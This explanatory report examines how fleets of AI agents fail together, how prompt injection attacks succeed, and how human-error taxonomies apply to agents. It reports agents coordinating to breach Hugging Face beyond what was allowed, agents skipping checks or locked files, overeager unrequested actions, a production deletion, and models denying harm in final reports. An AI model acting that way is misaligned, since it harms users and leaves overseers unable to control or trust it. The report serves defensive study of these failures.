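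Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. That figure doesn't apply to agents in general, because these 533 were already doing something OpenAI had not allowed, and most agents in the test never found the messages. Some that found them refused to help. Still, the agents varied little once they were in contact, and a test of one isolated agent could not have revealed this.

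Ordinary use might be less risky. OpenAI later tested how often a model compromised infrastructure during the same cybersecurity evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. Even so, a company with 1,000 copies has 1,000 chances for one to start something that the others join.

### Limits on the whole fleet

Even with a $500 cap per refund, 1,000 copies that each make one wrong refund can lose $500,000, as much as refund agent B lost in its single worst error. The company therefore also needs a cap on the total. If the copies normally refund about $10,000 an hour together, the payment system could stop at $15,000 and wait for a member of staff. The shared error then costs at most $15,000 before someone looks at it. This works for all three kinds of joint failure, because the payment system only has to add up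 amounts. However, a busy sale could also reach the cap and delay genuine refunds.

A staggered rollout limits how many copies a flaw introduced by a new version can affect. The company updates 10 of its 1,000 copies, waits, and then updates the rest. If the flaw appears in ordinary work during the wait, it affects 10 copies instead of 1,000. But waiting a month would almost never reveal the flaw in the deletion example, which has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any month. A staggered rollout also doesn't help if the old version already had the flaw and a change outside the agent triggers it, as with the gift cards.

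Agents that coordinate can make a staggered start useless. OpenAI launched further sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found messages left by earlier agents and joined in. Clearing the messages once was not enough either, because agents had soon set up a new message board after OpenAI unintentionally erased an earlier one while rebuilding a shared service at the start of July. New copies therefore need a separate workspace, and the company has to monitor any service that several copies can write to.

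Separate credentials mainly limit cascades. If all 1,000 copies use one password that opens every customer's records, one confused copy can delete everything. If each copy has its own password that opens only the records of the customers it is serving, a confused copy can delete only those records, and the company can cancel its access without stopping the others. Separate credentials also show which copy did what. They don't help against a common cause, such as a flaw in all 1,000 copies, because each copy can still delete the records it is allowed to open. To stop all the copies, the company needs one switch that suspends every copy's credentials at once.

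OpenAI has since moved towards this kind of separation. It says it is building more isolated workspaces for its agents and has added network controls so that one compromised task cannot by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. It also now requires monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all tests that involve tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, so a new kind of incident might take longer to detect.

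A checker should also have a different origin from the agent it checks. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own developer. METR had a similar problem in its investigation because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the break-in, to review more material than people could read. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had been deliberately misleading.

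A large panel of checkers can come from only a few model families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) applies the effective-number formula to families of related models. If a panel has eight members from one family, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and three from other families, the eight are equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes but can outvote the other three. *Hidden Clones* therefore considers giving each family a single vote, which helps when one family is much larger than the others and every family is right more often than not.

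The safest checker is often something other than a language model, such as a payment system that compares a refund with the price on the original order. That system doesn't read the customer's message, so it cannot repeat a model's misreading of it. People can also do the checking, although they can miss some of the same errors as automated approvers.

### Whether diversity is worth its cost

One objection to using different models is that all but one will be worse than the best model available, and they may still make the same mistakes. There is good evidence for both points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of models, and none was significantly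 better than a team of copies of the best model. Chen also concludes that combining models rarely beats the best model when the answers can be checked.

Using less similar models may reduce shared failures, though not eliminate them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit similarities in their writing. It then measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, beyond what chance would explain. This excess was 48% lower for the least similar pairs than for the most similar ones, though still above zero. The study shows an association, not that swapping one model for another would cause the improvement, but it suggests that a company can find more independent models by measuring their differences rather than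 going by the developer's name.

The objection is also much stronger for voting than for checking. In a vote, weak members can overrule the best one. A checker that can only block actions cannot introduce a wrong refund, so its weaknesses cause delays instead. Suppose an agent makes 100 wrong refunds. A checker built on the same model catches 90% of errors in general but only 20 of these, because it has the same flaws as the agent. A weaker, unrelated model catches 70% of errors in general but 60 of these, so it lets through half as many wrong refunds. These numbers are invented, but a company can get real ones by running each candidate on errors its agent has already made. It should also count the correct refunds each candidate blocks, since a checker that blocked everything would catch all 100 errors.

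Running a mixture of models as the agents themselves is harder to justify. Suppose the company replaces 500 of its 1,000 copies with a different model that wrongly deletes records three times as often. A flaw in one model can then affect only 500 copies, but the expected number of wrongful deletions doubles from one a month to two. A cap of 50 deletions a day across the fleet would limit the damage from a sudden shared failure much more, without adding any errors. One advantage of the mixture over a cap is that if the company has to suspend every copy of one model, the other 500 copies can keep working.

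## Failures that an attacker can cause

Manipulability, the last property in the error profile, concerns failures that an outsider causes on purpose, unlike those described so far. An attacker chooses what the agent reads and can try again after a failed attempt, so a failure rate measured on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to manipulability.

Suppose a refund agent pays the wrong account whenever a request contains a particular combination of details, which appears in one in a million ordinary requests. A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a month would expect this error about once every eight years. But someone who discovers the combination can put it in every request. With caps of $500 per refund and 20 refunds an hour, they could take $10,000 an hour until the shop noticed.

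An attacker can try repeatedly and may need only one success. By the rule of three, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts, and sending 300 emails costs almost nothing.

An attacker can also choose which harm the agent causes. Most of an agent's ordinary mistakes may be mild, but an attacker will aim for the most valuable thing the agent can reach. If outsiders can influence an agent, the company should judge it by the worst harm its permissions allow rather than by its typical mistake.

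### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Computer security had a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which the user had no permission to change. That file was in the same system directory, so the compiler was able to write to it and overwrote the billing records.

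Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It holds authority for one purpose, and someone else gets it to use that authority for another. His remedy was to attach authority to each request. If users had been required to supply their own right to write to a file along with the file's name, the compiler could not have used its own right to overwrite the billing records.

An agent is easier to confuse than a compiler. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that a language model receives everything as one sequence of text and cannot reliably distinguish its user's text from the rest. If an email in the user's inbox contains an instruction to forward all password-reset messages to a stranger, the agent may follow it. Willison named this attack prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes it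 from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into giving them material that its developer forbids. Prompt injection usually harms the agent's own user.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) applies Hardy's point to agents: a valid credential does not establish which actions are authorised, so security teams must check on whose behalf an agent is acting. This check works well for a refund agent if each conversation gives access only to the identified customer's orders, because a customer who manipulates the agent can then misuse only their own. It is less effective for an email assistant, because a malicious email arrives while the assistant is doing a genuine task with the user's full authority.

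Criminals already use prompt injection. Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026) summarises research by the security company Zscaler, which documented two active campaigns against coding agents. After reading hidden instructions on a website, four of the 26 models Zscaler tested paid an account that the attacker controlled.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

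Some of the newest agents do much better. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but did not see the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

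Trajectory Labs ran the agents in different permission modes. An automated check reviews the agent's actions in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review mode, but not in the least restricted modes. The counts for GPT-5.6 Sol below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
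| Claude Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0 of 720 |
| Latest Claude models, on average | No added safeguards | 0.09% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 42 of 720 (5.83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 137 of 720 (19.03%) |

Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Full Access mode. The value of Claude's auto mode is much harder to measure because the models resisted nearly all the attacks themselves. If the 0.09% average covers the same three Claude models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left auto mode only about two attacks to prevent. The evaluation therefore can't show how well auto mode would protect a weaker model.

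The comparison between the two companies has some limits. Trajectory Labs connected every agent to its own browser tools, which left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. This may have affected the comparison, because OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. The most important limit, which applies to all the agents, is that Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none were designed to defeat Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

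### What no successes in 720 attempts shows

If all 720 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true success rate for these attacks below about 0.4%. That is a good result, but less reassuring against an attacker who can keep trying. At a rate of 0.4%, they would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 720 attempts.

The attempts were probably not independent, because each scenario appeared ten times. If an agent either resists a scenario every time or fails every time, ten repeats provide no more information than one. The evaluation then effectively has only 72 independent trials, and the bound rises to about 4%. If the results of repeats have a correlation of 0.5, each scenario counts as about 1.8 independent trials under the effective-number formula for correlated estimates, and the bound is roughly 2.3%.

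Results for an older model suggest that the outcomes of repeated attacks can be strongly related. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had risen to 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level by about the eighth attempt and come very close to 100% long before the 200th. Some attacks probably failed however often the tester repeated them, while others eventually succeeded. The bound near 4% is therefore the safer one to use for the Trajectory Labs result.

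Neither bound applies to attackers who adapt. Both hold only if future attacks resemble the 72 scenarios, but an attacker can study the agent and look for an attack the scenarios missed. Suppose there are 10,000 possible attacks and an agent is vulnerable to ten of them every time. A random sample of 72 has a 93% chance of including none of the ten. An attacker who finds one can use it on every attempt, so the success rate rises from 0.1% to 100%. If the company runs 1,000 copies of the agent, the same attack will work on all of them.

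Willison (2025) reports in *New prompt injection papers* that researchers defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks, although most of these defences were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates.

### Newer results from the developers

OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Sol show that an attack's chance of success depends heavily on its route. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model, and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside material. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, nearly 300 times the 0.01% rate for direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. A refund agent that only chats with customers mostly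 faces direct attacks, but one that also reads attached documents or follows links needs to be judged by the higher failure rate.

Anthropic's results have also improved. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, which puts an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate if the scenarios are independent. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports.

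A model that resists prompt injection may still be vulnerable to other kinds of manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model at the time on an external test of indirect injection. But the model was somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. That would be a serious weakness in a refund agent, because a customer could falsely claim that a manager had approved the refund.

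*FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long business tasks, records successful attacks on frontier models from every provider it tested, including Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. PromptArmor is a security company with an interest in finding such weaknesses, but a working attack is better evidence of whether a model is vulnerable than a low success rate measured with attacks that failed.

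These percentages can't be used to rank the developers, because the attacks differ from test to test and a rate after 15 attempts isn't comparable to a rate after one. Results for a single model can also vary widely with the setting. Many attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded through a graphical interface, but all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. A company using a published figure should therefore check that the agent's tools and the attacker's number of attempts were similar to those expected in its own deployment.

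### Restricting combinations of access

A company can limit what a successful attack could do even if nobody can establish how often attacks will succeed. Attackers can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and advises users never to give an agent all three.

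A tool for using GitHub, a site where programmers share code, failed this rule. It could read public issues (bug reports that anyone can file), open private code, and publish what it found in a pull request, a proposed change to a project. An attacker only had to file an issue containing instructions to do this. An agent that reads incoming emails and the user's private calendar passes if it can only display a plain-text summary to the user. The text has to be plain because, as Willison points out, loading an image or offering a link to click can also send data out.

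The lethal trifecta covers only stolen data. An agent could read a malicious email and delete the user's files without sending anything to anyone. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes this gap by combining outside communication with the power to change things. An agent may have no more than two of these properties in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
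- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Meta illustrates the rule with four imaginary agents.

| Agent | Untrustworthy inputs | Sensitive access | Changes or outside messages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fails |
| Travel assistant | Yes | Yes | Only with the user's confirmation | Passes |
| Web researcher | Yes | No | Yes | Passes |
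| Internal coding agent | Filtered out by author | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The email assistant can satisfy Meta's rule if it reads only messages from trusted senders, or if a person checks each draft before it goes out. The shop's refund agent breaks the rule as it stands, because it reads customers' messages, uses their records and pays out money. Having staff approve every refund would fix this, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent. The rule also allows other reliable checks. For ordinary refunds, a payment system that pays only the original card, and never more than the original price, could reasonably serve as one.

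The order in which an agent has its permissions also matters. Meta describes an agent that starts by browsing the web without access to private data. It can later open internal systems if it permanently loses its ability to communicate outside at that moment. The agent may have read malicious instructions by then, but it can no longer send anything to the attacker. Software has to remove the permission, because an agent under an attacker's influence can't be relied on to give it up.

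Shi and colleagues express a more general version of this idea as a ratio:

Safety margin = (trust in what the agent has read × trust in its plan) / risk of the action

The agent acts alone if the margin is high, needs a person's approval if it is moderate and must stop if it is low. In an invented example, a payment has a risk of 0.5 and the agent's plan has a trust score of 1. If the agent's inputs also score 1, the margin is 2. If the agent then reads a stranger's web page and the score for its inputs falls to 0.2, the margin drops to 0.4 and the system can block the same payment. The hard part is choosing the trust scores. A company can avoid this with a simpler rule, such as no payments to new accounts after the agent has read an outside page.

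An agent can satisfy the Rule of Two and still be dangerous. In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected to calling an agent safe when it combines untrusted input with the power to change state, because that combination can cause harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads public comments and can post from a company's official account has no private data to leak, but an attacker could use it to publish a fraudulent link to thousands of customers.

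Meta acknowledges that the Rule of Two also doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. In Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, the agent had sensitive access and could make changes, but nobody had planted instructions for it. An agent with only those two properties passes the rule, so a company also needs size caps and delays.

Meta doesn't measure how much its rule reduces agents' usefulness, but it acknowledges that some popular uses will be hard to fit within the rule. One example is agents that run in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective.

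### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Another approach lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text decide what it does. In 2025, Willison wrote that he had seen alarmingly little progress on prompt injection until Google DeepMind published *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The paper's system, CaMeL, uses two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material, but has no tools and can only return pieces of information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before using a tool.

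Suppose an employee asks such a system to process the return requests in the shop's inbox. The program might extract an order number from each email, look up the order and refund the original card if the policy allows it. An email can't redirect the refund to a different card, because the program has no step for changing the card. A customer can still supply someone else's order number, so the software should check that the order belongs to the sender.

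An agent that has to "do whatever the emails ask" can't meet this standard. Nobody can write its program before reading the emails, and a program written afterwards would let their contents determine the agent's actions. This partly explains why CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as managing email and making bank transfers, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That loss seems acceptable for an agent that moves money. However, the protection covers only actions, and a malicious document can still make a summary misleading. If a person then acts on that summary, the attacker may get the same result more slowly.

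### Whether low attack rates make these rules unnecessary

These restrictions are a daily burden, and successful attacks on the best agents have become rare in tests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, who suggested the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This objection is often right when losses are small and recoverable. Suppose an agent reads ten documents a month that contain an attack, and each attack has a 0.4% chance of success. An attack would then succeed about once every two years. If the worst result is a wrong payment of $500, the expected loss is about $250 a year, and paying staff to approve every transaction would cost far more.

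The same rate is unacceptable if one successful attack could expose every customer's medical records. An attacker who targets that particular agent could also succeed far more often than the rate suggests. Willison responded to Anthropic's results by asking for more independent confirmation. He doubted that auto mode could stop an attack hidden in a third-party software package that looks like a normal part of a project. He said he would keep looking for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

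Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a successful attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, calls him one of the most credible researchers working on prompt injection. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the main form of the attack worked in three of five runs, and variants worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger acknowledges that five runs are too few for a precise rate, but the 95% interval for three successes in five starts at about 15%, far above either bound from the Trajectory Labs evaluation. Both results can be accurate because Rehberger, unlike Trajectory Labs, designed his attack for this product.

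Despite its own result, Anthropic says that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A company could reasonably let a well-tested agent read customers' emails and issue refunds of up to $500 to the original card without approval. It should not let the same agent read those emails if the agent can also access the full customer database and send files outside the company, because the company could never get leaked records back.

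## What classifications of human error add

An agent can do serious harm without an attacker, as the PocketOS agent did. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) collected public reports of agent incidents and found no attacker in 62 (86%) of the 72 that did real harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN et al., 2026) lists 81 cases in which a generative AI agent acted and someone suffered real harm, and 34 (42%) of those had no attacker. Some of the gap probably comes from what each catalogue includes. For example, Wang and colleagues excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and counted attack campaigns from threat reports separately. But even at 42%, ordinary mistakes account for a large part of the known harm. Safety researchers have spent decades classifying the ordinary mistakes people make, largely to work out which remedy suits each kind.

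### Skills, rules and knowledge

The engineer Jens Rasmussen distinguished three levels of human performance in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983). *Skill-based* behaviour runs without conscious control, as when someone rides a bicycle, and the person usually can't explain how they do it. In *rule-based* behaviour, the person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored rule, such as a recipe or an emergency procedure. In *knowledge-based* behaviour, when no stored rule fits, the person has to make a plan and predict its effects from an understanding of how the system works.

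A refund agent does something similar at each level. It fills in the fields of a tool call (skill), applies the shop's returns policy (rule), and improvises when a customer wants a refund on a gift card that the policy doesn't mention (knowledge). The comparison is loose, because a language model produces all three by the same process.

The useful part is the warning that people may keep looking for a rule to apply when none fits. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an operator told Congress that he had interpreted a gauge according to an emergency procedure that covered only accidents the designers had foreseen. Another said that "we were still trying to determine which procedure to go by", although nobody had written one for that situation. A shop therefore shouldn't rely on its agent to notice when the policy doesn't cover a case. The payment software can hold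 any refund for a product type it doesn't recognise and send the request to staff.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

*The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter by the psychologist James Reason, starts from what the person intended. In a slip, the person has the right plan but carries it out incorrectly. In a lapse, they forget part of the plan. In a mistake, they carry out a wrong plan as intended, either because they misapplied a rule or had no rule and too little knowledge. His chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* adds deliberate departures from a rule, which people usually make to get the job done.

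The human examples below come from these chapters. Of the agent examples, the slip is invented, the lapse comes from Wang and colleagues' catalogue, the mistake comes from the PocketOS agent's own explanation, and the violation comes from an incident log described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

| Kind | Human example | Agent example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A doctor writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 | An agent enters a refund of $540.40 instead of $54.04 | Undo, or confirmation that shows the amount |
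| Lapse | A nurse gives a dose late | An email assistant loses the instruction to only suggest deletions, and deletes over 200 emails | A checklist, or state stored outside the model |
| Mistake | A junior doctor doesn't know that kidney patients need a different dose | An agent guesses that a deletion will affect only staging | Narrower scope, or a second opinion |
| Violation | A railway worker stands between moving wagons to couple them | An agent's deployment fails a check, so it retries with an option that skips the check | Limits on authority |

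An agent that slips still has the right plan, so showing it or its user the wrong amount next to the right one will often be enough to catch the error. Confirmation is less useful for a lapse, because the request doesn't show the forgotten step. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, recommends checklists and reminders for both slips and lapses. For an agent, software can store the restriction instead. If the email system had kept deletion switched off until the user enabled it, the assistant couldn't have deleted anything even after losing its instruction.

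When an agent makes a mistake, asking it to confirm its plan achieves little, because the plan assumes the wrong fact. The company needs a second opinion from someone with different information, or a scope so narrow that the wrong plan can't work. When an agent commits a violation, it already has the rule, so another reminder may not change much. The deployment system should make the check impossible to skip.

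Limits on authority can also cause violations. British Rail prohibited workers from standing between wagons until the wagons had stopped, but some couplings were too short to connect unless the moving wagons were pressing against each other. Workers could do the job immediately only by breaking the rule, and some died doing so. A company that blocks an agent's usual way of doing a task should therefore provide a permitted way, or at least let the agent hand the task to a person.

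### The act and the conditions around it

In *Human error*, Reason (2000) separates active failures, the unsafe acts of people on the spot, from latent conditions, the weaknesses that designers and managers left in the system beforehand. These conditions largely determine how much harm an error does. In the earlier chapter, he gives the example that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while using the wrong control in a nuclear plant can be catastrophic.

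At PocketOS, the active failure was a single delete command. The latent conditions, such as the overly broad token and the lack of a delay, existed before the agent started work. Fixing either of these would have prevented the deletion or made recovery much easier, whether the agent's error was a slip, a mistake or a violation.

To test how much such conditions matter, Wang and colleagues turned 96 incidents into 108 offline tests, each based on the condition that the original report blamed. Nearly all the tests had a control version without that condition. Five current models did the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the condition, and in at most 1% without it. Differences between the tests explained 75% of the variation in how often harm occurred, compared with 2% for differences between models.

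The choice of model still matters. All five models were fairly recent, and older or weaker models did the reported harm in 23 tests that the five had passed. But a company choosing between current models would probably gain more by fixing the conditions.

One test recreated the start of the Hugging Face break-in with 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only copy instead, none did. In another run, the agents had a rule against messaging each other, but 39 of the 50 without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests removing access to the board is safer than prohibiting its use.

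### Anthropic's four causes

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. An *overeager* agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve of. An agent making an *honest mistake* misjudges what the action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy. The other two reasons are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own.

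Honest mistakes closely match what Reason calls mistakes. Slips and lapses have no obvious place in the list, since an agent that mistypes a file name hasn't misjudged anything.

Overeager agents often have no stated rule to violate, even when their behaviour looks like a violation. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer them. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), one benchmark found that Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated what it was authorised to do, and in 17.1% when it did not. Much overeagerness may therefore be a mistake about permission, which a clear statement can prevent. Some overeagerness persists even with clear instructions, since Kimi K3 sometimes bypassed a locked file despite a written rule. Reason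 calls a mixture of mistake and violation a "misvention". The PocketOS agent's action seems to be an example, because it worked around a credential problem while wrongly assuming that only staging was at risk.

Prompt injection has no category of its own in Reason's scheme. The nearest human case is an employee who pays a forged invoice. The employee has made a mistake, but a fraudster caused it deliberately and can do so again. A second reviewer helps less here if they see the same forged invoice.

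A misaligned model would be closest to a saboteur. Reason treats sabotage separately from ordinary violations, because people who commit ordinary violations don't want the bad outcome. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it said it did not see misaligned behaviour of this kind in practice.

In all four cases, Anthropic's defence is to block the action. Blocking works even when the cause is unknown, but it must catch every dangerous attempt. To reduce the number of attempts, a company has to know what causes them.

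### Whether agents err like people

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that the usual defences against mistakes rely on two features of human error. People's mistakes cluster, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too. People also tend to be unsure when they are wrong, because they often know what they don't know. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model's errors are spread almost evenly across subjects, and that the model sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

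The claim about doubt has held up fairly well. In Princeton's 2026 results, newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rate, but their confidence on customer service tasks still barely distinguished good runs from bad ones. Wang and colleagues used a model to review 164 harmful sessions and found that the agent never named the hazard before acting, although in 64 of them it had already read something that revealed the hazard.

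Agents sometimes doubt their work but don't act on the doubt. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at research tasks. The most common failure, found in 82.5% of the attempts, was "uncorrected self-awareness", a label that suggests the agents noticed a problem and carried on.

Schneier and Sanders's claim about clustering looks weaker for agents. In Wang and colleagues' tests, all five models did harm in 18 cases and none did in another 51. These errors cluster around situations, much as human errors do. Reason describes British studies in which a few railway signals accounted for a large share of the red lights that drivers passed. The test results don't refute Schneier and Sanders's claim, which was about subjects rather than situations. They also exaggerate the clustering, because Wang and colleagues chose situations that had already led to an incident.

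Schneier and Sanders acknowledge some similarities between human and AI mistakes, including a tendency to give familiar answers. James Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips happen when a strong habit takes over. In 1982 a Welsh bus driver took his usual single-decker route in a double-decker and hit a low bridge, killing six people. Agents also seem to favour the obvious way to do a task. When Wang and colleagues added a safe way to finish the task without mentioning it, harm still occurred in 67% to 100% of sessions. Naming the safe way in the task reduced this to between 17% and 60%.

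Some remedies for human error don't apply to AI agents. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one job for too long, but an agent doesn't get tired. For the same reason, a company can ask an agent the same question many times, which few employees would tolerate.

### Studies that sort real failures by cause

Wang and colleagues assigned a main cause to each of 199 incidents. Prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in untrusted material, caused 82. High-impact actions that nobody had to approve caused 27, agents leaving their assigned scope caused 27, actions on the wrong target caused 25, and malicious tools or packages caused 21. Only eight involved breaking an explicit rule. Among the 72 incidents with real harm, wrong targets caused 23, unapproved high-impact actions caused 21, and prompt injection caused only two. Most of the other prompt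 injections were demonstrations by researchers. If future incidents resemble those so far, a company that set permissions from the full list would worry too much about prompt injection relative to wrong targets.

These counts depend on the people or models that assign the causes. The standard measure of agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

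κ measures how well labellers agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two AI models labelled Wang and colleagues' incidents, and a third settled disagreements. κ ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 across the six questions they answered. The third model also relabelled the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels, and chose the same cause for 55 of them (κ = 0.70). Kumar and colleagues don't report κ because their second reviewer could see the first reviewer's labels.

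Agreement is harder to establish for rare failures. Suppose two raters review 100 sessions and each flags two violations, with no overlap. They agree on 96 sessions, yet κ is about −0.02, because chance alone would produce slightly more agreement. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found values this low when it compared an AI judge with human raters on two rare kinds of violation, and attributes them mainly to this effect. But a company setting permissions needs to know that the two raters in the example didn't agree on a single violation. The same judge scored 0.85 on improper file reading and only 0.37 on whether the agent had followed its instructions.

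Categories based on visible behaviour may be easier to apply. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases and attributed their agreement to such categories, though they were classifying errors made by AI judges rather than by agents. *AgentRx* (2026) also reports near-perfect agreement among three raters, on a similarly small sample of 30 agent runs.

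A consistent classification of failures may still not help prevent them. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes operators who first sorted an agent system's failures by where they occurred, but abandoned the scheme because the same fault kept appearing in unrelated places. Sorting by mechanism let them fix a fault everywhere at once. *Taxi* (2026) identifies a mechanism that a company could act on, which is drawing a conclusion from a failed or empty search. DeepSeek agents did this 5.6 times per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.0 for Claude agents. At DeepSeek's rate, a 100-step task has about a 43% chance of including at least one such error, assuming the errors are independent. A shop could set its payment software to refuse a refund if the order search found nothing.

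### Whether an agent can commit a violation

HSE defines a violation as a deliberate departure from a rule, and even a slip is an action that doesn't match what the person intended. A reasonable objection is that nobody can observe an agent's intentions, if it has any. Asking the agent isn't reliable either, since in Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

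A company can avoid the question by classifying failures according to what stops them. Wang and colleagues did this with 208 harmful sessions. They returned each session to the moment before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They repeated the test after changing one thing, such as adding a warning. A change counted as a remedy only if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length failed to do so. The human categories in this table are an interpretation and do not come from their study.

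| What happened in the repeats | Sessions | Nearest human category |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the request for the step, or the pressure to take it, stopped the harm | 63 | None, because the task itself called for the step |
| A warning about the hazard stopped the harm, whether early or late | 53 | Mistake |
| Repeating the rule in the user's message stopped the harm | 32 | Lapse |
| The harm kept recurring and no change stopped it | 42 | Violation |
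| The harm rarely recurred | 14 | Slip |

A session can appear in more than one of the first three rows, and 34 of the 208 fit none of the study's categories. HSE warns that human errors, too, don't always belong to a single category. The test is also very strict, because with five repeats, the statistical rule that Wang and colleagues describe is met only if the harm falls from five out of five to zero. In some of the 42 sessions in the "violation" row, a warning may therefore have reduced the harm, but not by enough to meet the rule.

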